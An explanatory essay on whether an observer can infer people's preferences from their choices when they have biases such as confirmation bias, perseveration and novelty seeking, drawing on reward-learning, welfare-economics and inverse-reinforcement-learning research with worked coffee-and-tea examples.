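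Confirmation bias is harder to describe as a taste. After two good cups on Monday and two bad ones on Tuesday, the coffee drinker expected 0.17 from coffee and −0.23 from tea. An unbiased woman would choose the same way on Wednesday if the drinks were worth that much to her. For her choices to match on Thursday too, the drinks' worth to her would have to change according to how Wednesday's cups turned out. Her reward function would have to depend on her history, so that each morning a drink was worth whatever the biased learning rule would have led her to expect. She would also have to think only about the present cup. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers this case because a state can include everything that has happened so far. Such a woman would be odd but conceivable, since people do grow fond of things that have gone well for them.

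Both redescriptions fail if the reward function can depend only on outcomes, so that the same drink is always worth the same to the same person. The man goes to the new café 73% of the time while it is new and 38% of the time once the novelty has worn off, and no fixed values for the two cafés could produce both figures. Fixed values also can't explain why the woman spends months on coffee and then months on tea from machines that are equally good. The changes must therefore come from the planner. This requirement doesn't exclude every rival, since an indifferent planner with a reward of zero satisfies it.

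The requirement is itself a normative assumption. An observer who adopts it has decided that newness can't be part of what anyone wants, and must also hold that a joke is worth as much the fifth time someone hears it as the first.

Sometimes such an assumption is plausible and very useful. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, imagine a person who has just seen a coin land heads six times in a row. He chooses to receive blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, he chooses the opposite. If he commits the gambler's fallacy, believing that a run of heads makes tails more likely, then both times he assigned blueberries to the outcome he thought likelier, so he must prefer them. If he instead likes betting on a change, his choices reveal nothing about which fruit he prefers. Kőszegi and Rabin favour the fallacy as an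 explanation because it also makes sense of behaviour in other situations. Attributing this mistake to him lets them infer his preference between the fruits, but only because they assume that he cares about the fruit and not about the coin.

### The traveller

Suppose a traveller spends ten nights in a city and always eats at a restaurant she hasn't tried, even though she found a good one on arrival. She isn't searching for a favourite, so either she mistakenly overvalues new restaurants or she enjoys the newness. Dinner at the good restaurant is worth 0.6 to her. Dinner at an untried one is worth 0.5 on average, apart from its newness, but she picks it because she adds a bonus of 0.3 for newness when she chooses.

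In one version of the story, she comes home wishing she had gone back to the good place. The bonus was a mistake, and she got 5 from ten dinners when she could have had 6. In the other version, she is glad she ate somewhere new every night. Newness was part of what she wanted, so she got 8, and would have had only 6 by going back.

A friend who steered her back to the good place every night would make her better off by 1 in the first version and worse off by 2 in the second. He should therefore steer her only if he thinks the probability of regret is above two thirds. Watching ten thousand more dinners would not change his estimate, because both versions predict the same dinners. He can still make a sensible decision, but he must get the probability from something other than her restaurant choices.

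### Assuming that people are nearly rational

The most common reply is to assume that people come close to getting what they want. This excludes the reversed planner, which does as badly as possible at every step, but not the other two degenerate pairs, because both are perfectly rational. The greedy planner always earns the maximum reward, and if every reward is zero, every choice is optimal.

Economists know the same problem in another form. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always set the reward for an action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This makes coffee worth −0.08 and tea −2.53 for the woman who orders coffee on 92% of mornings. These rewards fit her behaviour perfectly and make it optimal, whatever she really wants.

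An observer who assumes that people are nearly rational will favour the explanation that the traveller values novelty, because it implies that she makes no mistake. More generally, when a bias and a preference explain the same choices equally well, the observer will infer the preference. If the bias is the real cause, the observer will then help people to keep making their mistakes.

Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which this assumption leads to false confidence. Someone has nine days to complete a tedious task and finishes it on the last day. A rational person would do it at once or not at all, so after six days of delay, a model that assumes she is nearly rational assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A model that allows for inconsistent discounting never assigns this a high probability. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the assumption also requires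 even a noisily rational learner to have a perfect estimate of what each action is worth.

### Borrowing evidence from other tasks

Another approach is to assume that a person makes the same kinds of error in different tasks. If the observer already knows what the traveller wants in one task, he can learn her planner there and apply it to the others. Otherwise the assumption doesn't settle her case, since she may add a bonus to new restaurants, books and songs, or she may enjoy newness in all three. People's errors also may not carry over between tasks, as the unstable learning rates in the experiments on pain and mental effort suggest.

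Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. This assumption is reasonable because the rules define winning and a professional presumably wants to win. With the reward fixed, and some restrictions on the form that beliefs could take, the researchers could infer what each player believed about how the direction of a serve affects the chance of winning.

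Shah and colleagues, who tested both known rewards and near-rationality on simulated people, had a program learn the planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues train a program on many examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards, so that it infers rewards directly from behaviour without learning a planner. In most of their experiments with a simulated robot arm, the program learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their rewards. In some experiments the arm consistently reached for the wrong place, in the most extreme case the mirror image of the goal. The program could still infer the goal when the error was regular enough to reverse, whereas methods that assume near-rationality failed completely in many such cases. In another experiment, the task was to pick up an object and move it to a goal,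 but the arm only pointed towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards.

From the labels, the program can learn whether the arm was heading towards its goal or away from it, which it can't infer from behaviour alone. But the labels can't separate people who behave identically. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions and with enough data, the inferred reward approaches the average over all the rewards that could have produced the behaviour. Suppose half of the travellers in the training examples regretted their dinners and half treasured them. The program would value a dinner at an untried restaurant at 0.65, the average of 0.5 and 0.8, and recommend it to all of them over the familiar one at 0.6.

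The method also requires the new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training examples, so a program that learned from tourists might misjudge restaurant critics. And someone has to know the true rewards in the training tasks, but with human participants the experimenter controls only the payoffs. People may care about more than money, as Wittmann's participants perhaps did when they favoured unfamiliar photographs. Treating the reward as known is therefore a normative assumption too, although it may be a mild one in a game for money.

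### Asking people and looking inside them

An observer can also ask people what they believe, which helps most with confirmation bias. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, and this assumption misled the first observer of the coffee drinker. If he had asked her, she might have told him that the coffee machine works on three mornings out of four and the tea machine on one in four. He could then have used those figures to interpret her orders without knowing her learning rates. He could also have compared her answer with the display, which shows that both machines work half the time. A woman whose tastes really changed with her history could have given the correct figures.

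A false belief about a machine is a mistake on almost any view of what the person using it wants. But the traveller may know exactly how good the restaurants are and still choose the new one, so the observer needs to know how she feels about that choice.

In the essay *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong proposes using regret, in the everyday sense. Suppose someone receives either a sword or an iPhone by chance, and says he is happy with the sword or unhappy with the iPhone. His behaviour alone shows only which words follow which gift. If the observer assumes that expressions of regret are accurate, it also shows that he prefers the sword. He might still, perversely, want the sword, want to lie about it, and fail at lying. The observer can test this by giving him a chance to try for the sword. If he tries to get it and then says that he wanted it, any remaining explanation based on irrationality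 must be more complicated, so simplicity again helps the observer choose between explanations.

Regret would distinguish the two travellers, especially if someone first told them how the dinners they gave up compared with the ones they had. But regret isn't always reliable. A traveller may say she regrets nothing because she is talking to the friend who planned the trip, and some people regret everything. Armstrong suggests asking people when their regret is genuine, and a second essay, *Normative assumptions*, considers other things people say about themselves. Using each of these as evidence means trusting another kind of statement.

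Regret is a less reliable sign of confirmation bias, because the bias can suppress it. The coffee drinker has no regrets, since she believes tea is worse. Someone could show her the full record of both machines, but if she weighs it as she weighs her experience each morning, she will give it a third of the weight she would give a record that favoured coffee. Her lack of regret is therefore weak evidence that she chose well.

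Other people's judgements are another source of evidence. Armstrong notes that almost everyone regards anchoring, the effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay, as a bias rather than a human value. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, which an observer could try to adopt. But people don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. People were also divided about the walker who gave in to doughnuts, and they might agree even less about someone who never eats at the same restaurant twice.

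The observer could also examine how a decision is made. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. Bob has been betting as if he holds those cards, and Alice decides to stay in. She may want to win money and be judging by the probabilities, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be judging by his confidence. Her decision fits both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites. The observer could tell which she wanted by seeing whether her calculation used the cards or Bob's behaviour. He would first have to know what each part of the calculation represented, which is much harder in a brain than in a labelled computer program.

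Even deciding what counts as a choice can require a judgement about the mind. Steinhardt and Evans describe a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. A program that counts the blow as an action will treat it as evidence of what he values, but video of his movements can't show whether he chose to strike.

Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, concludes that a person's having certain preferences is an interpretation and not a fact about the world. If this means that no fact separates the two versions of the traveller, it seems too strong, because one of them wishes she had gone back and the other doesn't. It is still open to interpretation whether that wish or the excitement she felt at the door of each restaurant should count as what she wants.

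### Welfare economics when people make mistakes

Economists face the same decision when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, describe the traditional method as observing what people choose and assuming they are fully rational. They propose inferring preferences and mistakes together, using explicit extra assumptions like the one about fruit and coins. The drawback is that someone who rejects those assumptions can reject the conclusions.

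Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid claims about what people really want. Roughly, they count x as better than y for a person only if she never chooses y when x is available. This standard never overrules a person's choices, but it often leaves options unranked. The coffee drinker chooses coffee in some months and tea in others, so neither counts as better for her. Bernheim argues in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that a standard based directly on choice avoids possibly unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives.

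An observer who uses this standard still has to decide how to describe the options. If the traveller's options are "a restaurant I have tried" and "a restaurant I haven't tried", she always takes the untried one, so it counts as better for her even in the version where she regrets it. If her options are particular restaurants, neither counts as better, because she ate at the fish restaurant on Sunday when the noodle bar was open, and at the noodle bar on Monday when the fish restaurant was open. To choose between these descriptions, the observer has to decide whether newness can matter to the traveller, and her choices fit both descriptions.

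## Whether choices can tell one bias from another

Even if the observer has established that the coffee drinker's loyalty to one machine is an error, he still has to identify which error it is. Confirmation bias can keep people doing the same thing, but so can perseveration, the tendency to repeat earlier choices whatever their outcomes. In the experiment behind *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task*, some participants kept pursuing an avatar that very rarely reacted well to them. They may have given too much weight to its few friendly reactions, or they may have chosen it because they had chosen it before. The researchers attribute the pursuit to perseveration. An observer who considered neither explanation would have concluded that these participants liked the avatar.

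### Two women with the same habit

The coffee drinker has a neighbour who uses the same two machines, each of which fills a cup half the time. A cup of either drink is worth 1 to both women. The coffee drinker has her usual learning rates of 0.3 and 0.1, so she expects 0.75 from the coffee machine and 0.25 from the tea machine, and she chooses coffee on 92% of mornings. The neighbour gives all outcomes the same weight and correctly expects about 0.5 from each machine. But she tends to keep pressing the same button, and she also chooses coffee on 92% of mornings.

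The two errors are easy to confuse because confirmation bias often leads people to repeat a choice whatever the outcome. When the coffee drinker and her friend compared cups at the café, her preference for coffee grew on the day both drinks were good and on the day both were bad.

Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, put both tendencies into one model. To the expectations Q, with their different learning rates, the model adds a trace C of how much the person has chosen each option lately:

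P(coffee) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(Q_coffee − Q_tea) − φ(C_coffee − C_tea)])

Here φ sets how strongly the traces affect her choice, as β does for the expectations. After each choice, the traces change by a fraction τ:

chosen option: new C = old C + τ(1 − old C)

other option: new C = old C − τ × old C

With τ = 0.4, one coffee leaves a trace of 0.4 and five in a row leave a trace of 0.92. With τ = 1, only the latest choice counts. The coffee drinker has φ = 0. The neighbour has a single learning rate of 0.2, τ = 0.4 and φ = 2.5. Her traces settle near 1 for coffee and 0 for tea, so her log odds of choosing coffee are 2.5, a probability of 92%. As before, these figures ignore the effect of the few mornings when either woman chooses tea.

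If φ is negative, the person avoids what she has chosen lately, so novelty seeking looks like perseveration with the sign reversed. The two are not quite opposites, because the trace depends on recent choices, whereas novelty depends on how often someone has encountered the option at all. Suppose the man who orders from the board hasn't had a flat white for a year. With a negative φ, he would be as drawn to it as to a drink that appeared today, but with a novelty bonus he would be drawn only to the new drink. This test isn't possible in an experiment that uses the same two symbols throughout.

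### Observations that separate the errors

The model gives these chances that each woman chooses coffee:

| | Coffee drinker | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary morning | 92% | 92% |
| Only the tea machine worked yesterday | 85% | 82% |
| Only the coffee machine worked yesterday | 96% | 97% |
| Every cup has long been worth twice as much | 99% | 92% |
| Someone else has ordered for a week and hidden the results | 92% | 52% |

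Both women respond to outcomes by similar amounts, so an observer who compared only their behaviour after a bad morning for coffee would need hundreds of such mornings to tell 85% from 82%. The two are easier to tell apart when the cups are worth more, because the coffee drinker's bias lies in what she expects to get. Doubling the value of the cups doubles the effect of her bias but leaves the neighbour's habit as strong as it was.

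Forced choices can separate the errors if they interrupt a habit without changing expectations. The last row of the table assumes that a choice made by someone else leaves no trace, so both traces fade. *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?* (Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, 2025) makes the same assumption. The test separates the errors less well if the women see the results. Chambon and colleagues found no confirmation bias after forced choices, so a week of watching the machines could also correct the coffee drinker's expectations. If she learned at a rate of 0.2 that week, her chance of choosing coffee would fall to about 63%.

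Showing each woman the outcome of the option she didn't choose helps most at the beginning. When the machines are new and both women expect 0.5 from each, an empty cup of tea lowers the coffee drinker's expectation of tea by 0.15, while a full one raises it by only 0.05. The neighbour's expectation changes by 0.1 either way. Once the coffee drinker's habit has settled, a full cup raises her expectation of tea by 0.075 and an empty one lowers it by the same amount, so an observer who starts watching then has missed the clearest evidence.

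Several simpler tests don't work reliably. Palminteri and Lebreton proposed three signs of confirmation bias: settling on a favourite among equally good options, adapting slowly when the better option becomes the worse one, and preferring a gamble to a safe option with the same average payoff. In simulations, Vidal-Perez and colleagues found that perseveration also produces the first two signs. Perseveration doesn't produce the preference for the gamble, but confirmation bias produces it only when the bias is stronger than usual. They also tested a sign that Katahira proposed in 2018, based on how the last two outcomes combine to affect the next choice. In a task where the odds never change, learners with any amount of perseveration, positive or negative, also showed this sign.

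Another proposed experiment has four options. Two pay 2 on average and two pay 1, and within each pair one option's payoffs vary more. In the first phase, people choose between a high-paying and a low-paying option and see both outcomes. They mostly choose the high-paying options, so someone with confirmation bias overweights the best results of the high-paying options and the worst results of the low-paying ones. In the second phase, people choose between options with the same average and see no outcomes. Confirmation bias should lead them to choose the more variable of the two high-paying options and the less variable of the two low-paying ones. Perseveration should produce no preference, because people have chosen the paired options about equally often, and a taste for risk should lead them to choose the more variable option in both pairs. The design has worked in simulations, which assume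 that people learn as the model describes.

### How much of the bias survives

The 2017 experiments by Palminteri and colleagues had seemed to favour confirmation bias over perseveration, but their perseveration model allowed only the latest choice to affect the next one. Sugawara and Katahira repeated the task online with 143 people and let the effect of past choices build up gradually. They fitted a model with two learning rates and no perseveration to the choices of people who saw only the outcome of the option they chose, and found that these people learned more from good surprises than from bad ones. This difference shrank when they added perseveration based on the latest choice alone, and it disappeared when they added gradual perseveration. The confirmation bias they found when people saw both outcomes also shrank and then disappeared. In both settings, no model fit better than one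 with gradual perseveration and no bias in learning.

They then reanalysed the 2017 data. The bias disappeared in the experiment where people saw only their own outcomes, and a much weaker one remained in the experiment where people saw both. But in data from Niv and colleagues, people had learned more from bad surprises than from good ones, and adding a trace did not remove this difference. That task included forced choices, which Sugawara and Katahira suggest may have weakened the influence of past choices.

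In reply, *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (Palminteri, 2023) reanalysed a larger dataset of nine experiments from four papers, with 363 people and 126,192 choices. Adding gradual perseveration to the model significantly reduced the estimated confirmation bias, but the bias remained in most experiments and in the combined data. If the model properly separates confirmation bias from perseveration, people have both.

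In a PsyArXiv preprint from September 2025, Vidal-Perez and colleagues tested whether the model separates the errors, using data from the same four papers, which they divide into ten experiments. For each participant, they fitted a model with perseveration and a single learning rate, then used it to simulate 1,001 sets of choices by learners with the participant's habits but no confirmation bias. When they fitted the combined model to these choices, they still found a confirmation bias in nearly every experiment, along with estimates of φ that were too low.

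Part of the problem was the usual fitting method, which assumes in advance that φ is probably close to zero. This lowers the estimate of φ, so the learning rates have to account for the remaining repetition. Without that assumption, the false bias shrank but did not disappear. In simulations of the 2017 task with both outcomes shown, it remained detectable until each learner had made about 7,000 choices, whereas most of the experiments had 200 to 400. At one choice a morning, the observer would need 19 years to see 7,000. He could get a useful estimate sooner, because the false bias became much smaller well before that point, but a few hundred choices may still mislead him.

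Sugawara and Katahira had also tested their method on simulated choices, and their estimates correlated with the true parameters at 0.75 to 0.98. This is consistent with the later result, because a high correlation shows that the method ranks people correctly, and it can do so while overestimating everyone's bias.

The false bias can appear even in a group that leans towards novelty. Vidal-Perez and colleagues, who treat novelty seeking as negative perseveration, found that strong habits create a large false confirmation bias, while equally strong alternation creates only a small error in the opposite direction. The errors therefore don't cancel out. When they simulated a population with an average φ of −1 and no learning bias, they still found an average difference of 0.04 between the confirming and disconfirming learning rates.

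To correct for this, they compared the bias estimated from real participants with the false bias that perseveration alone would produce in the same experiment. They measured bias as the difference between the two learning rates, and also as that difference divided by the sum of the rates:

| | Usual method | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between learning rates | 6 of 10 experiments | 5 of 10 |
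| Difference divided by sum | 8 of 10 experiments | 4 of 10 |

The 2017 experiment that showed participants both outcomes passed the new test on both measures. The data from Sugawara and Katahira's 143 participants failed on both, so small samples can't explain all the failures. Across the ten experiments combined, the bias remained highly significant on both measures. The average difference in learning rates was around 0.1, about half the coffee drinker's 0.2.

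This is good evidence that confirmation bias in learning exists, and that earlier studies overstated how large and widespread it is. It helps less with any one person, because the new test shows whether a group has more bias than its habits would explain, while an observer needs to know how biased this particular woman is. Vidal-Perez and colleagues say researchers still need a method for estimating one person's bias without systematic error.

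### Low expectations and look-alike models

People's initial expectations can also distort the estimates. Suppose the neighbour tries a new machine that gives either a full cup, worth 1, or nothing. She expects 0.2 from it and learns at a rate of 0.3 from every outcome. A full cup would raise her expectation by 0.24, and an empty one would lower it by 0.06. An observer who assumes she started at 0.5 would calculate a surprise of 0.5 in either case. To explain the same changes, he would need a learning rate of 0.48 for good surprises and 0.12 for bad ones. He would conclude that she is strongly biased towards good news, although she has no learning bias.

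*The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* (Ni, Sun and Li, 2023) shows with real data that assumptions about people's initial expectations can change which bias researchers find. In the first experiment, 27 people chose between pairs of symbols to win points or avoid losing them. When the researchers assumed that everyone began with an expectation halfway between the possible outcomes, they found no significant difference between learning from good and bad surprises. When they instead estimated each person's initial expectation from the choices, they found that it was usually low and that people learned more from bad surprises. A second experiment, with odds that drifted over 100 choices, gave the same result, so the initial expectation still mattered after longer experience.

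The models in that study have no term for perseveration, and the combined model in the earlier dispute does not estimate initial expectations. Correcting for either omission tends to reduce the apparent advantage of good news, so correcting for only one may leave some of the false bias. Still, people with high learning rates under one assumption about initial expectations usually had high ones under the other, even when the average bias changed direction.

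Researchers can also pick the wrong model. *Individuals with problem gambling and obsessive-compulsive disorder learn through distinct reinforcement mechanisms* (Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 people with pathological gambling and 29 with obsessive-compulsive disorder to 34 people with neither. Before interpreting the results, the researchers simulated choices from four models and checked which model fitted each simulation best. When the simulated learners had both perseveration and different learning rates, the correct model fitted best in 47% of simulations, and the model with perseveration alone did so in 37%. The researchers therefore left the combined model out of their main analysis, although including it did not change the differences they found between the groups.

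In all three groups, different learning rates best explained choices made to win points, while perseveration best explained the choices the same people made in the same session to avoid losing them. People may really behave differently in the two cases. But the study's measure of perseveration covered only one previous choice, a short memory that Sugawara and Katahira found inadequate, so some of what looked like biased learning may have been a habit built up over several choices.

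### Which error is more useful

If choices don't show which bias a person has, an observer could ask which one people are more likely to have developed. In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025) simulated the evolution of both. Each generation contained 1,000 learners who made 160 choices and saw only the outcomes of the options they chose. Learners left no descendants if they were in the bottom 5% for how often they chose the better option, and two each if they were in the top 5%. After 200 generations, the researchers checked which tendencies had spread. They repeated the simulation 100 times for each environment.

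When the odds stayed the same, learners evolved to give more weight to good surprises in every run of every environment but one. In that environment, the options paid 45% and 95% of the time, and the bias evolved in only 36% of runs. Perseveration varied more between environments. It evolved in every run when learners had 80 choices with each pair of options, but in none when the options paid 45% and 55% of the time. When the options swapped places during the task, perseveration never evolved, and learners tended to alternate instead. With 31 swaps in 160 choices, they also evolved to learn more from bad surprises than from good ones.

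Hoxha and colleagues suggest that the bias helps by exaggerating the difference between options, as in Lefebvre and colleagues' simulations, whereas perseveration helps only once the learner has found the better option. This gives some reason to expect biased learning in people, but it is little help in diagnosing the neighbour, because people may carry a habit from a setting where it helped into one where it doesn't, and the simulations selected for correct choices in simple games.

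### What the wrong name does to the inferred rewards

An observer can be wrong about which bias a person has and still infer her preferences correctly. Suppose he thinks the neighbour has the coffee drinker's confirmation bias, and he knows that β is 5 and that both machines work half the time. He watches her while she has a coffee habit, and again when she has a tea habit after the coffee machine has been out of order for a month. She chooses her usual drink 92% of the time in both periods. He solves the same two equations as he did for the coffee drinker and correctly concludes that each drink is worth 1 to her.

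He was partly lucky. Let L_c be her log odds on coffee in the coffee habit, and L_t her log odds on tea in the tea habit. If c and t are the worths of the two drinks, both explanations give

c − t = (L_c − L_t)/5

so he will correctly infer how much more she values one drink than the other, whichever bias he names. But the confirmation-bias model also gives

c + t = (L_c + L_t)/2.5

In the perseveration model, L_c + L_t is 2φ, which depends only on the strength of her habit. If each drink were worth only 0.2 to the neighbour, she would make the same choices, and he would still conclude that each was worth 1. He would know which drink to bring her but would greatly overestimate how far she would walk to get it.

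When the machines are not equally reliable, the observer who assumes confirmation bias can also get the neighbour's preference backwards. Suppose coffee is worth 0.6 to her and tea 0.5, and the coffee machine works 70% of the time and the tea machine 30%. She chooses coffee 98% of the time in her coffee habit and tea 76% of the time in her tea habit. The observer infers that coffee is worth about 1.06 and tea about 1.23. He would still recommend coffee at these machines, because the coffee machine works much more often. At a café where both machines were equally reliable, he would bring her tea although she prefers coffee.

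Both models are wrong if choosing a drink makes her enjoy it more, which Vidal-Perez and colleagues mention as another possible source of repetition. She would then like coffee more while she has the coffee habit, and an observer who treated the whole habit as an error would underestimate how much she currently likes it.

An observer who infers the right preference but the wrong bias may still offer the wrong help. Suppose again that each drink is worth 1 to both women, and that the coffee machine wears out and works only 30% of the time, while the tea machine still works half the time. The coffee drinker still expects 0.56 from coffee and 0.25 from tea, so a friend could help by correcting her expectations. Her neighbour already knows that tea is the better choice, so the friend would help her more by ordering it for her for a week.

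## What happens when the model of the bias is wrong or must be learned

The observer who worked out how much the coffee drinker valued coffee and tea had an exact model of her only bias. Real people have several biases, and anyone who models them will get some details wrong. The harm depends on how the errors combine, and correcting for only one of two biases can make an observer's estimate of someone's preferences less accurate than correcting for neither.

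### Two biases that cancel out

Suppose again that each machine fills a cup half the time and that a cup of either drink is worth 1 to the coffee drinker. Confirmation bias leads her to expect 0.75 from the coffee machine and 0.25 from the tea machine. This time the bias follows her belief that coffee is better, as it followed people's expectations in the pain experiment, so she expects these values whichever button she presses. She also has a novelty bias, which leads her to add 0.5 to tea when she chooses, because she has tried it less. This bonus would fade if she drank enough tea, but after years of coffee it lasts for the few weeks that we observe her. She therefore compares 0.75 for coffee with 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 for tea, and orders each half the time.

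Four observers try to infer c, the worth of a cup of coffee to her. All of them know that β is 5, that both machines work half the time and that tea is worth 1 to her. They differ only in which biases they correct for:

| Correction | Equation | Inferred worth of coffee |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5c = 0.5 | 1 |
| Confirmation bias only | 0.75c = 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Novelty bias only | 0.5c = 0.5 + 0.5 | 2 |
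| Both | 0.75c = 0.25 + 0.5 | 1 |

The observer who ignores both biases gets the right answer because his two mistakes cancel. The observer who corrects only for confirmation bias knows more about her mind, but wrongly concludes that tea is worth three times as much to her as coffee. If the tea machine wore out and worked only 20% of the time, this second observer would still recommend tea, even though she would get an average value of 0.5 from coffee and 0.2 from tea.

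Whether correcting for confirmation bias alone helps depends on the size of the novelty bonus. If the bonus is n, an observer who corrects for neither bias infers that coffee is worth 2 − 2n, and one who corrects only for confirmation bias infers 1 − 4n/3. The partial correction improves the estimate if the bonus is below 0.3 and makes it worse if the bonus is between 0.3 and 1.5. It also helps when both biases push the same way. If coffee were the newer drink and received a bonus of 0.5, the first observer would infer a value of 3 and the second 1.67. But confirmation bias usually favours what a person already drinks, while novelty bias favours what she doesn't, so these two biases are more likely to cancel than to reinforce each other.

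### Good predictions and wrong wants

All four observers expect her to order coffee on half of all mornings, and she does, so seeing more orders from the same machines won't show any of them that he is wrong.

Steinhardt and Evans warned in 2017 that a model that is wrong about a person's aims can predict her behaviour better than one that has her aims right but is slightly wrong about how she pursues them. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. An observer who thinks she enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. An observer who knows her goal could predict all 100, but if he is a little wrong about how she pursues it, he might get only 98. Anyone choosing between the two by their predictions would pick the observer who is wrong about what she wants. The mistake would show only if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because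 she would take it when that observer expected her to continue the boring work.

Steinhardt and Evans find it reasonable to expect that the details of a person's work would reveal her goal, but they point out that language researchers once expected something similar. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet programs that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted the next word better than programs that used trees. The available data make the problem worse. Companies tend to have short records of many people, or long records of what people do online and none of what they do elsewhere. Their data may show a student's visits to Wikipedia without showing the exam she was studying for.

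### When a small error does limited harm

Hong and colleagues looked for conditions under which a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward function. They measure the error in a model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single decision is

model error = Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)]

Here p(a) is the actual probability that the person takes action a, and q(a) is the probability the model assigns to a when given her true reward function. The error is zero if p and q are equal for every action. In the original example, where the coffee drinker had only confirmation bias, she ordered coffee 92% of the time. A noisy-rational model given her true tastes predicts 50%, so its error is 0.42.

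Their main result is that, under two conditions,

(distance between inferred and true reward)² ≤ (2/k) × model error

With unlimited data, the observer picks the reward function under which his model fits her behaviour best. The true reward function fits worse than this one by at most the model error, which is how far the true one falls short of a perfect fit. If the fit worsens steeply on both sides of the best point, any reward function that fits nearly as well must be close to it. The constant k measures this steepness. At the two machines, if tea is worth 1 and coffee between 0 and 2, k is about 0.44 for the noisy-rational model. The formula then limits the error in the worth of coffee to 1.4, and the observer who ignored her confirmation bias was wrong by 1.

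He could not have worked out this limit himself, because the model error depends on the true reward function, which he is trying to find. He can only check how well his model fits with the reward function he has inferred, and that fit was perfect.

One condition is that a single reward function fits the data best. The other, strong log-concavity, makes k greater than zero. Roughly, it means that as an outcome becomes more valuable, an action that has started to become less likely never becomes more likely again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate has got better. Hong and colleagues assume this of both the person and the model, and show that it can fail even in a nine-square grid, where going up is best if the unknown reward is low or high but not if it is in between.

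Confirmation bias can meet both conditions. In the coffee habit, her log-odds of choosing coffee are 5(0.75c − 0.25t), where t is the value of tea. This is linear in the values of both drinks, which is enough for log-concavity as long as those values lie within known limits. A single reward function fits best if the observer knows the value of tea or has also seen her in a tea habit. A novelty bonus also meets both conditions if the observer knows its size. If he has to infer the bonus, no single reward function fits best, because choices alone can't separate the bonus from the option's value.

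The result also explains what went wrong in the example with two biases. Given her true tastes, the model that ignored both biases correctly gave coffee a probability of 50%, so its error was zero. Adding confirmation bias alone changed the prediction to 92% and raised the error to 0.64. Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people will give better inferred rewards. This is true if "better" means predicting more accurately from the true reward function, but a model that includes more correct psychology won't necessarily infer rewards better.

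### Simulated walkers and real pilots

Hong and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds for natural biases. In three small grid worlds, a simulated walker could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1. It had to avoid lava, and each step had a 30% chance of taking it in a direction it hadn't chosen. Some walkers underestimated this risk, and others discounted the future too steeply. The observer modelled them all as noisily rational and tried to infer the goal's value. The error in its estimate grew with the bias, but less than proportionally to the error in its model of the walkers.

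They found the same in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which a pilot steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was from the behaviour of simulated pilots, who either misjudged how strongly the engines would push them sideways or had not finished training.

For human data, the researchers recorded ten people playing the game and trained a program to imitate their pooled play. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the observer a series of models that mixed a near-perfect pilot with this imitation. The observer located the pad more accurately as the imitation's share of the mix grew, and there was no sign that a small remaining error in the model could make the estimate badly wrong.

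This is encouraging, but the test was favourable. The demonstrator was the imitation program itself, so the observer's models moved in a straight line towards the exact truth. An observer who discovers only one of a person's two biases doesn't move along that line, and may move away from the truth.

The theoretical limits for particular biases are also loose. If the person's discount factor is γ and the observer assumes γ′,

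model error ≤ 2 × number of actions × largest reward × |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the limit is 3.6, over eight times the model error from ignoring the coffee drinker's bias. The formula still rules out unlimited damage from this source, as long as the conditions hold.

### When a small error ruins the inference

Without those conditions, Hong and colleagues prove, an arbitrarily small model error can lead to a badly wrong inferred reward function. Their example involves a choice from a continuous range, such as how much milk to put in a cup. An observer sees a woman fill her cup entirely with milk and infers that she loves milk. In fact she prefers almost none, but she overrates one extremely narrow range of amounts, which happens to include a full cup. Because the range is so narrow, this bias hardly changes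 her behaviour overall, so the model error is tiny even though the observer infers the opposite of her true preference.

The proof places the quirk exactly where the observer has data, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice. It also requires a continuous range of actions, because if a woman is choosing between only two buttons, a strong quirk can't be limited to a small part of her behaviour.

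*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) reaches more pessimistic results that don't depend on a quirk of this kind. It proves that the noisy-rational model still leads an observer to the right best actions exactly when the person, whatever her reward function, takes the truly best actions most often in every state and takes every other action at least occasionally. If the observer also has to rank all policies correctly, the only harmless mistake is a wrong value of β. If the observer's model instead assumes perfect rationality, no mistake is harmless.

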